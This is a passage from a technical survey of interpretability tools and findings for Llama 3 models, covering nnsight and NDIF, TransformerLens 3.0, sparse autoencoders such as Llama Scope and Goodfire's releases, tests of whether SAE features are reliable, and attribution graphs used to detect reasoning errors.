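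Its main example is the edit that makes Llama 3.1 8B continue "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The program is shown below, without the line that imports the library and with a few lines combined.

| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")` | Reads the model's structure from Hugging Face, with placeholders where the parameters will go |
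| `mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj` | Selects the matrix that shrinks the MLP's expanded vector. The count starts at 0, so this is the 17th of the 32 layers |
| `neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]` | Picks three of the 14,336 numbers in the expanded vector |
| `with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):` | Starts recording instructions for a run on a remote server |
| `mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10` | Sets the three numbers to 10 at the last token, the second "the" |
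| `out = lm.output.save()` | Marks the model's output as something to keep |
| `last = out["logits"][:, -1].argmax()` | Finds the next token with the highest score, after the run |
| `print(lm.tokenizer.decode(last))` | Prints that token as text |

The edit is equivalent to a steering vector at a single token. The MLP's output is the sum of the columns of the selected matrix, each multiplied by one neuron's activation. If neuron j originally has the value z(j) and its column is w(j), then setting the three neurons to 10 adds

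(10 − z(394)) w(394) + (10 − z(5490)) w(5490) + (10 − z(8929)) w(8929)

to the residual stream. The remaining 15 layers then process the altered vector as usual. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the example to demonstrate the software. They don't explain how they chose the neurons or compare them with three random ones, so it isn't evidence that these neurons represent truth.

With ordinary PyTorch hooks, the intervention takes six lines instead of three. The researcher has to define a function, attach it, run the model and detach it. If they forget to detach it, the edit stays in place for every later run.

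nnsight records the indented lines after `with` as an *intervention graph* instead of running them immediately. The graph is a list of operations with links that show which values each one needs. Some links carry values out of the model, such as the output that the program saves, and others carry values in, such as the 10s. When the block ends, nnsight inserts the graph into the model's own sequence of computations and runs the two together. Because of this deferred execution, a mistake might only appear at the end, so nnsight can first do a trial run with placeholders to check that the shapes of the vectors fit.

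The graph can't contain loops. A researcher can copy a value from layer 5 into layer 16, but can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same run, because the model computes layer 16 first. To make that change, the researcher runs the model twice, saving the layer 20 value in the first run and using it in the second.

Another of their programs runs Llama 3.1 8B on two prompts together, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". It copies the sixth layer's output at the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", and the model then completes the second prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

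The wrapping design also has drawbacks. The same parts have different names in different model families, so researchers must adapt a program that uses Llama's path `model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj` before running it on GPT-2. nnsight exposes the inputs and outputs of each part of the developer's code, so values computed inside a part, such as a head's attention weights, can be harder to access than in TransformerLens, which has a hook for them. nnsight also doesn't fold weights, so researchers must apply γ themselves when they use the logit lens.

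### The National Deep Inference Fabric

An intervention graph is small, and nnsight can save it as a text file and send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service built around this feature, keeps models loaded on a GPU cluster, receives graphs from researchers, and returns the values they asked to save. The only change a program needs to use NDIF is adding `remote=True`. Researchers at Northeastern University lead the project, with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

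Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that most interpretability work used models far behind the best available, so they wanted to let outside researchers study larger ones. Anthropic's Garcon already let the company's staff inspect large models remotely, but it ran any code they sent, so each user needed a separate copy of the model for safety. Their NDIF service accepts only graphs made of known operations. Each edit applies to one user's run and leaves the shared parameters unchanged, so many people can use the same copy.

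However, in the system the paper describes, requests wait in a queue and the model handles them one by one. The researchers simulated between 1 and 100 users who each requested the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. The researchers planned to start combining several users' requests in one run.

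The benchmarks compare running nnsight on the researcher's own GPUs with sending the same experiment to NDIF. Each test swaps activations in a single batch of 32 prompts.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model on own GPUs | 6.0 seconds | 43.6 seconds |
| Setting up on NDIF | 0.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| One batch on own GPUs | 0.33 seconds | 1.99 seconds |
| One batch on NDIF | 1.00 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

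NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. Each batch takes longer than it would locally, so the advantage disappears after eight or nine batches with the 8B model and a little over 110 with the 70B model. Researchers who have enough GPUs will usually do better to run long experiments on them. Those who don't can't fit a 70B model on their own machines, so the comparison hardly matters to them.

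NDIF also did much better than Petals, an earlier service that spreads a model across volunteers' computers, when users edited activations, though the two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction. Petals users have to download an activation, change it and send it back, whereas NDIF makes the edit on the server. NDIF can also compute the result there and return only, for example, the difference between two tokens' scores.

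NDIF is most useful for Llama 3.1 405B, whose matrices it splits across many GPUs. When a graph reads or edits an activation, NDIF gathers the pieces of that activation, applies the operation to the whole vector, and splits it up again, so the researcher can write the same program as for the 8B model. Outside researchers tried this in a pilot programme, although the published benchmarks stop at 70B. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also include sample code for training a probe on the 405B model, but it gives the probe 4,096 inputs, the right number for the 8B model. The 405B model's vectors have 16,384 numbers, so anyone who copies the code has to change the input size.

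Researchers still need Meta's approval to use Llama through NDIF, because nnsight downloads the model's description from Hugging Face before sending a request, and only users with access to the model can download it. NDIF also hosts only a selection of models, so researchers have to check that the one they need is loaded before planning an experiment. A laboratory with its own cluster can install the free server software and host any models it chooses.

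### TransformerLens 3.0

By 2025, TransformerLens was falling behind in supporting new models. A funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects, described how much work it took to reimplement and check each new architecture. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) called this the library's biggest problem and said the number of unanswered requests for specific models kept growing. Jonah Larson had taken over as main maintainer in February 2026 from Bryce Meyer, who designed much of the new system.

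TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, keeps Hugging Face's implementation and adds an adapter for each architecture. The adapter records which parts of the original code are the attention block, the MLP, and so on, and attaches hooks with the same names in every model. Researchers can still use one set of names across models, as in the old design, but they now run Hugging Face's implementation, as they would with nnsight. Automated tests compare each adapter's output with Hugging Face's.

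The release supported 48 architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. The project page now lists more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families. Most of these are presumably fine-tuned versions that share an architecture, and TransformerLens keeps a separate record of the models it has verified end to end.

Earlier versions of TransformerLens folded weights automatically, but version 3.0 loads them unchanged, which can alter the numbers in an old experiment. According to the library's *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, calculating each layer's contribution to a score from unprocessed weights gives wrong results. In the earlier folding example, an old script written for the row (6, 2) would get (3, 4) and compute 5.0 instead of 8.8. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model restores the old behaviour, but the scores may then no longer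 match Hugging Face's exactly. The right setting therefore depends on the experiment, and a paper should state which one was used.

Large models are still a weak point for TransformerLens. Earlier versions had a setting for splitting a model across several GPUs, which Llama 70B needs. The new loading function lacks that setting, and according to the migration guide, the replacement is still being worked out.

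### Whether the tools favoured Llama

Llama no longer has much of an advantage in either library. TransformerLens 3.0 also covers Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and DeepSeek, and nnsight can wrap any of them. The remaining differences come from architecture. DeepSeek's recent models compress their keys and values, so TransformerLens can't offer the hooks that edit the inputs to queries, keys and values separately. OLMo 2 normalizes after each block instead of before it, so some hooks with the usual names read from a different point. Support for Mamba, a design without attention, is experimental. Llama models up to 3.3 have none of these complications, but neither does Mistral 7B, which copied most of Llama's design. Llama's gated access also makes it slightly less convenient than an ungated model.

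The order of events suggests that tool support followed Llama's popularity more than it caused it. Gurnee and Tegmark published results on Llama 2 70B in October 2023, and so did Marks and Tegmark. TransformerLens added that model in version 1.16, at least six months later. The studies of Alpaca and of truthful answers in LLaMA-7B were even earlier and came with their own code.

Users also asked for Llama by name. In an Alignment Forum exchange included in *All of magnetoid's Comments + Replies*, the user magnetoid wrote that they were trying to replicate results on Llama 3 but that TransformerLens didn't seem to work with it. Nanda replied that the latest release had just added Llama 3. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports that the website, which lets users explore the features found inside language models, added the later Llama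 3.3 70B "by popular demand".

Good support probably increased Llama's use after that. A student is more likely to choose a model that loads in one line than one that needs a week of conversion work. Researchers without large GPUs could study the 405B model only because NDIF hosted it. The tools' example code may matter too. Every program in the nnsight paper that loads a language model by name uses Llama 3.1, so people who learn from it begin with Llama, but the TransformerLens quick-start example still loads GPT-2.

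## Llama Scope, Goodfire and the other public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3

TransformerLens and nnsight let researchers read the 4,096 numbers that Llama 3.1 8B computes for a token, but few of those numbers mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites them as a short list of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computing time, so published SAEs save other researchers work. Fudan University's Llama Scope covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, while Goodfire released SAEs for one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Later tests, some on Llama, have cast doubt on whether SAE features are the ones the model uses.

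### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rely on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations by giving each concept its own direction. These directions overlap, so each number helps represent many unrelated concepts. The overlap causes little interference between them as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

Suppose a model uses two numbers per token to represent four concepts: France is (1, 0), cooking is (0, 1), music is (−1, 0) and law is (0, −1). Text with France at strength 3 and cooking at strength 1 gives (3, 1), which is enough to recover both strengths. Text with France at 3 and music at 2 gives (1, 0), which looks like a weak mention of France. If France and music rarely occur together, the model loses little by giving them opposite directions.

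An SAE tries to find these directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise

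‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

In the example, an ideal SAE has four features whose encoder and decoder directions match the four concepts. If the biases are zero, it encodes (3, 1) as (3, 1, 0, 0), and the decoder recovers (3, 1) exactly. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0 + 4 = 4. Lowering the strengths to 2.5 and 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, so training favours the lower values. The penalty therefore makes the SAE underestimate how strongly its features are present, a problem called shrinkage.

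The TopK rule avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest strengths:

f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

With K = 1, the example becomes (3, 0, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 0), and the loss is 1. With K = 2, the reconstruction is perfect, but the description is longer.

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it balances these two goals. L0 is the average number of active features per token. Explained variance measures the reconstruction, and Llama Scope's developers define it as

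EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

For K = 1, this gives 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A common alternative subtracts the average activation from x in the denominator. If that average is (2, 0), the denominator falls from 10 to 2 and the same reconstruction scores 0.5. Percentages from papers that use different definitions are not directly comparable. A third measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

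A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so each feature describes a small part of what the MLP does. This helps researchers trace a computation through several layers. If we ignore rescaling and attention, the direct effect of feature i in layer 5 on feature j in layer 10 is i's activation multiplied by the dot product of i's decoder direction and j's encoder direction.

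### Llama Scope

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, worked with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after each layer, the attention block's output and the MLP's output, plus a transcoder for each MLP. Each came in two widths, with 32,768 and 131,072 features, which are 8 and 32 times the length of Llama's vector. Four positions, 32 layers and two widths make 256 networks, 64 of them transcoders. Together they have about 21 million features:

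4 × 32 × (32,768 + 131,072) = 20,971,520

Many of these must overlap, because the two widths describe the same activations and neighbouring layers contain much of the same information.

The training text came from SlimPajama, a public dataset of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Zhengfu He and colleagues cut each document to 1,024 tokens and put Llama's begin-of-text marker in front, but excluded the activations at that marker and at the end-of-text marker from training. This keeps the massive activations at Llama's first token from dominating.

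They also generated activations during training instead of saving them first. They estimated that saving them would take about 2 TB of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 MB per second, while their approach can train an SAE for an 8B model on a single A100. This suits a university laboratory, although the model must recompute the same activations for each SAE width.

One of three changes that He and colleagues made to the TopK method was to choose features by strength multiplied by the length of the decoder column, which measures how much a feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature with strength 3 and a column of length 0.5 contributes 1.5, so it ranks below one with strength 2 and length 1. With this change, they no longer had to reset every column to length 1 after each training step. The older version explained at least five percentage points less variance in their test, but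 they suspected bugs in their implementation of it, so the comparison is weak evidence for the change.

Second, they started K at 4,096 and lowered it to 50 over the first tenth of training. When they kept K at 50 throughout, the features became active only about a third of the way through. Both versions reached the same final loss, so the schedule mainly saves time.

The Llama Scope team made the third change after training, when they replaced TopK with JumpReLU, which keeps every feature above a fixed threshold. Suppose K is 2, one token has feature strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and another has 6, 1 and 1. TopK keeps the two strongest features for each token, so it discards the 3 and keeps a 1. A threshold of 2.5 keeps three features for the first token and one for the second, so the average is still two. With JumpReLU, whether a feature is active no longer depends on how strong the others are.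 The switch hardly affected explained variance.

The TopK SAEs had an L0 of about 50, compared with about 150 for SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty, and reconstructed the activations at least as well. In the three residual-stream layers that He and colleagues plotted in detail, the SAEs still explained only roughly 64% to 76% of the variance. The wider SAEs did better with the same number of active features.

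GPT-4o rated 768 features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their most strongly activating examples were, and the ratings showed no clear difference between the two training methods. The researchers' own check of a subset suggested that about 10% of the features had no discernible pattern. Both checks used only the most strongly activating examples, so they don't show whether a feature keeps its meaning when it is weakly active.

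#### Longer texts, the chat model and feature splitting

He and colleagues tested two SAEs from the middle of the model on text longer than 1,024 tokens, using 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. Researchers can therefore use these SAEs on documents of that length, with slightly lower accuracy.

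The SAEs also worked on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version, even though they were trained only on the base model. Zhengfu He and colleagues tested all 64 residual-stream SAEs on about 4,000 chat histories and found clear problems only in the last layer. In one middle layer, replacing the activations with the wide SAE's reconstruction raised the base model's loss by 0.162, making the correct next token about 15% less likely. The chat model's loss rose by only 0.090. They suggested that the chat text might simply be easier to predict despite small errors, so the result doesn't show that the SAEs suit the chat model better.

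Feature splitting occurs when a wide SAE has several specific features where a narrow one has a single general feature. Zhengfu He and colleagues started from a narrow SAE's feature for historical events that harmed humanity and looked for features with similar directions. The wide SAE had a feature that was active only on text about Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller SAEs was a general feature for historical movements. They took this as evidence that wide SAEs learn new features and not just frequent combinations of existing ones. But this example is only one cluster in one layer, and a Brexit feature in the SAE doesn't prove that Llama uses a separate Brexit direction.

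### Goodfire's preview, API and released SAEs

Goodfire began on 25 September 2024 with a public demonstration that let visitors chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct, see which features had contributed to an answer, and turn those features up or down. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE for the residual stream at layer 19. The team trained it with the ordinary sparsity penalty because they worried that TopK and JumpReLU produced some features that were active too often.

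The SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so Goodfire kept the part it missed. If ε is this error, then x = W_dec f + b_dec + ε. Changing one feature's strength from f to f′ and leaving ε alone gives

x′ = x + (f′ − f) d

where d is the feature's decoder direction. Turning a feature up is therefore the same as adding a steering vector, except that the direction comes from an SAE and not from contrasting prompts.

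Goodfire trained its SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. SAEs trained on ordinary web text also had interesting features, but these SAEs didn't transfer as well to chat. Goodfire suspected that many features controlling a chat model's style are active on the special markers between turns, which web text doesn't contain. Mixing in other kinds of text produced more varied features, but more of them were never active, and the rest seemed less useful for steering. Goodfire was judging how well features steer the model, whereas He and colleagues measured reconstruction, which may explain the good results they had on chat text.

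In December 2024, Goodfire opened Ember, an API that let users read and edit features in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In one demonstration, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using three features it had labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion".

McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, show that steering with one feature can make a model's answers factually wrong. They asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. Most facts were still correct at 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and all were wrong at 1.4. Claude still gave the answer at 1.4 a high score because it had been asked to grade coherence and pirate style, not accuracy.

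McGrath and colleagues also report that, in their experience, steering works best with narrow, very sparse SAEs near the middle of the model. Classification probably benefits from wider SAEs in early or late layers, depending on the task, so a single released SAE can't be the best choice for both.

Goodfire almost certainly published the SAEs themselves on 10 January 2025, the date its blog index gives for the announcement. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page lists the 70B SAE under February, but Goodfire's Hugging Face page shows that both repositories were last updated on 11 January, which rules out a first upload in February.

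Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct covers layer 19 and has an L0 of 91, while its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. Goodfire removed features it considered harmful from both, mostly ones connected with graphic descriptions of crimes in the chat data. According to McGrath and colleagues, the company removed about 30% of the features from the 8B SAE and 3.5% from the 70B one, but these figures include features that were never active, so the harmful share is unknown. Because of these removals, a researcher who finds no feature for violent crime in these SAEs can't conclude that Llama lacks one. Goodfire offered safety researchers the missing features on request.

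By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the demo and the API, according to a notice on its preview post. The SAEs can still be downloaded, but their pages refer readers to Ember for the feature labels. In 2025 Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced labels, example texts and an API for the 70B SAE, so its features remain usable without Goodfire's service.

#### What one layer can show

An SAE for a single layer can show which of its features are active there, and steering can show whether changing one affects the output. The SAE can't show where a feature came from, because the residual stream at layer 19 is the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs. It also can't show which later heads and MLPs use the feature. Researchers need SAEs or transcoders in several layers to trace those steps.

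Even steering tests can be misleading. Goodfire found that some features changed the output reliably while very similar-looking ones had almost no effect. It suggested that several layers build up a concept together. If layers 17 to 22 each add part of the concept, an edit at layer 19 leaves the later parts unchanged. Goodfire also found groups of near-duplicate features. Turning up one was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required turning down several. Failing to suppress a behaviour by turning down one feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

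Results from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B can't establish what happens in the 70B model. The two Goodfire SAEs learned their features separately, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the other.

### Smaller releases and the comparison with Gemma Scope

Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page lists an SAE from EleutherAI with about 262,000 features for the MLP at layer 23. Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs for seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Andy Arditi and a co-author used to study harmful personas. Researchers have released cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

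In October 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, used language models to write descriptions of the individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model has 458,752 of these neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. This method avoids training an SAE, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a short description less reliable.

The closest equivalent to Llama Scope is *Gemma Scope* (2024), a suite that Google DeepMind released two months earlier for its Gemma 2 models.

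| | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | October 2024 | January 2025 | August 2024 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B |
| Layers | All 32 | Layer 19 of 8B, layer 50 of 70B | All in 2B and 9B, a few in 27B |
| SAE positions | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
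| Transcoders | Every layer | None | 2B only |
| Features per SAE | About 32,000 or 131,000 | One width per model | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Typical L0 | 50 | 91 and 121 | About 100 in the recommended set |
| Trained on a chat model | No | Yes | Some layers of 9B |
| Training text | SlimPajama | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Google's own data |

Gemma Scope offers more model sizes and widths, so researchers can test whether a result depends on either. Llama Scope's advantages are its public training text and its transcoders for an 8B model. These transcoders have been easy to overlook. A year after He and colleagues described them, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no public transcoders existed for Llama 3.1 8B. Google has since extended its coverage to the Gemma 3 models with Gemma Scope 2. Goodfire covers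 only one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, much less than Llama Scope or Gemma Scope provides for smaller models.

### Whether the features belong to the model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) at EleutherAI compared SAEs trained on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. The SAEs should learn roughly the same features if, as researchers often say, an SAE finds the features inside a model. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

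Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B. For a smaller SAE trained on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% still appeared in only one run when they compared nine. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single run misses some interpretable features. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more features. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those trained with the usual L1 sparsity penalty.

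This matters for Llama Scope, which uses TopK and has one published version of each SAE. Zhengfu He and colleagues had found that the directions in their TopK and ordinary SAEs were much more similar than chance would predict, and concluded that the two shared a universal geometry. But directions can be much more similar than chance would predict and still fall far short of a similarity of 0.7, and any shared starting values would have made them more alike. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE, so Gemma Scope's users face a similar problem when they compare layers.

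The disagreement between runs may be less serious than the 30% figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Groups of them covered the same few dimensions in each run, but each run divided those dimensions differently. A researcher who relies on a single Llama Scope feature would benefit from retraining the SAE to check that the feature reappears.

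#### Comparisons with partly random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether standard tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned much less. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features.

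They then trained SAEs on real models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The scores below are for Gemma 2 2B. The probing test measures how well the single best feature identifies a property such as sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps features between two words so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French.

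| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The pattern also held for layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. When the probe could use five features, the best restricted SAE came within 3% of the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones and that passing these tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

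"Match" is too strong, however, because across both models the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The best-performing restricted SAE also had considerable freedom to learn. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a unit vector can meet that limit and still have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The fully fixed decoder is a cleaner test, and it did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The probing result is the most worrying, because even random directions scored nearly as well as learned ones.

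Some tests also evaluate only the encoder half of an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE made no meaningful difference on three of six benchmarks, including automatic scoring of feature descriptions. Those three depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. GPT-4o's ratings of Llama Scope were also based only on texts on which features were active, so they can't show that the decoder directions are right for steering.

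#### Transcoder features that copy neurons

SAEs and transcoders became popular partly because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same neuron.

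Llama's gated MLP makes this comparison less simple, because each neuron multiplies two numbers, g and u, that come from different input directions. When g is large and positive, the neuron's activation is close to g × u, and

g × u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

A strongly positive activation therefore requires a large g + u, and a strongly negative one requires a large g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two features, one for each sign. The positive feature's encoder is the sum of the neuron's input directions, and the negative feature's encoder is their difference.

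Neuron features were a minority of features in most transcoders but accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, they were also the most likely to reappear with a new random seed, and they accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the real MLP responds to small changes in its input. The other features may describe the MLP's output well without matching how the MLP computes it.

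Shabalin and Piotrowski's clearest example on Llama concerns addition. Earlier work had traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to add to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found copies of these neurons in three public transcoders. Removing the copies' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing other features that wrote to the same part of the output had no strong effect. A researcher who had only the transcoder might have reported the copies as newly discovered features, although the original neurons could be inspected directly in the model.

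Transcoder features still captured some concepts that individual neurons did not. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest activation was on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never was. Transcoders also separated the colour red from unrelated meanings that shared the same neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four. Llama Scope's narrow transcoders have a factor of only 2.3 relative to the 14,336 neurons in each of Llama 3.1 8B's MLPs, while the wide ones reach 9.1. The wide versions are therefore the safer choice for tracing computations in Llama, and comparing their features with the model's neurons takes little extra work because the neurons are already part of Meta's weights.

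## Findings made on Llama 3, 2024 to 2026

Most work on Llama 2 looked for single directions in the activations. The Llama 3 chat models could solve problems in several steps and stay in a role, and outside groups soon published SAEs and transcoders for them. Researchers used these tools to study harder questions, such as where a chain of reasoning goes wrong and whether a model is hiding something.

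The public SAEs also let outsiders repeat work done on closed models. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had found interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and could steer the model with them, but nobody outside the company could check this because they had no access to the model's internals. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the basic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Scope's narrow residual-stream SAEs for all 32 layers, which would otherwise have had to be trained first. In these tests steering was fragile and similar features were hard to tell apart. Both the model and the SAEs differed from Anthropic's, so the results are stronger evidence about Llama Scope than about Claude.

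### Attribution graphs and errors in reasoning

An attribution graph shows which parts of a model's computation contributed to one output, and by how much. In 2025 Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open library that computes such graphs by a method from Anthropic. It supported two small models with suitable transcoders, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the method works roughly like this:

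1. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, so that sparse features take the place of neurons. An error term holds whatever the transcoder misses.
2. Run the prompt and record the active features at each token. Keep the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed at their values from this run, so that one feature's effect on a later one is a simple multiplication.
3. Start from the output "Paris" and calculate how much each feature added to its score. Suppose a "Paris" feature of strength 5 added 5 × 0.8 = 4, and a "France" feature of strength 4 added 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 directly.
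4. Repeat this for the features themselves. The "Paris" feature's strength of 5 might consist of 4 × 0.75 = 3 from "France", 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "capital city" feature, and 0.5 from everything else.
5. Add up the direct and indirect routes. "France" contributed 0.4 directly and three fifths of the 4 points that came through "Paris", which makes 2.8 of the 4.4 points.
6. Remove the nodes and links with little influence, and interpret the remaining features from the texts on which they are active.

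The graph describes only a single prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, it also can't show why the model attended to "France".

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked whether the computational graph of a wrong reasoning step differs from that of a correct one. Most of the team worked at Meta. They chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct because the chat version reliably writes out its steps, and gave it logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For the expressions, they kept a step only if Llama 3.3 70B and a checking program agreed on whether it was correct. They discarded everything after the first error in each solution, since a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

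Zhao and colleagues computed their attribution graphs with circuit-tracer's code instead of writing their own. Llama Scope already included transcoders for the base model, but they trained and published new ones for the chat model. The training used 32 H200 GPUs, hardware that few universities could match.

They extracted summary numbers from each graph, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong. The main score below, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

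| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that were wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best other method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| AUROC, graph classifier | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| AUROC, trained on one other task (best case) | 61.6% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| AUROC, trained on all three tasks | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |

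The graph classifier beat every other method on all three tasks, but it is still far from a usable error detector because errors are rare. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. Catching 114 of them would mean flagging about 3,700 correct steps too, so only 3% of the flagged steps would contain an error. Zhao and colleagues say the method also takes too much computation for practical checking, and present it as a way to study errors.

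The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, it did worse than a simple measure computed from the model's output scores. The researchers concluded that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error from examples of each.

Zhao and colleagues describe the signal as a "structural fingerprint", but structure contributed little in their own test. Leaving out the measures of how the graph is connected lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 88.3%. The comparison with linear probes, which scored between 53% and 56%, is also less informative than it looks. For two of the three tasks, the best layer to probe was the token embedding,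 where the model has not yet computed anything. The probes read an average over the whole step and may have been a poor choice for the task.

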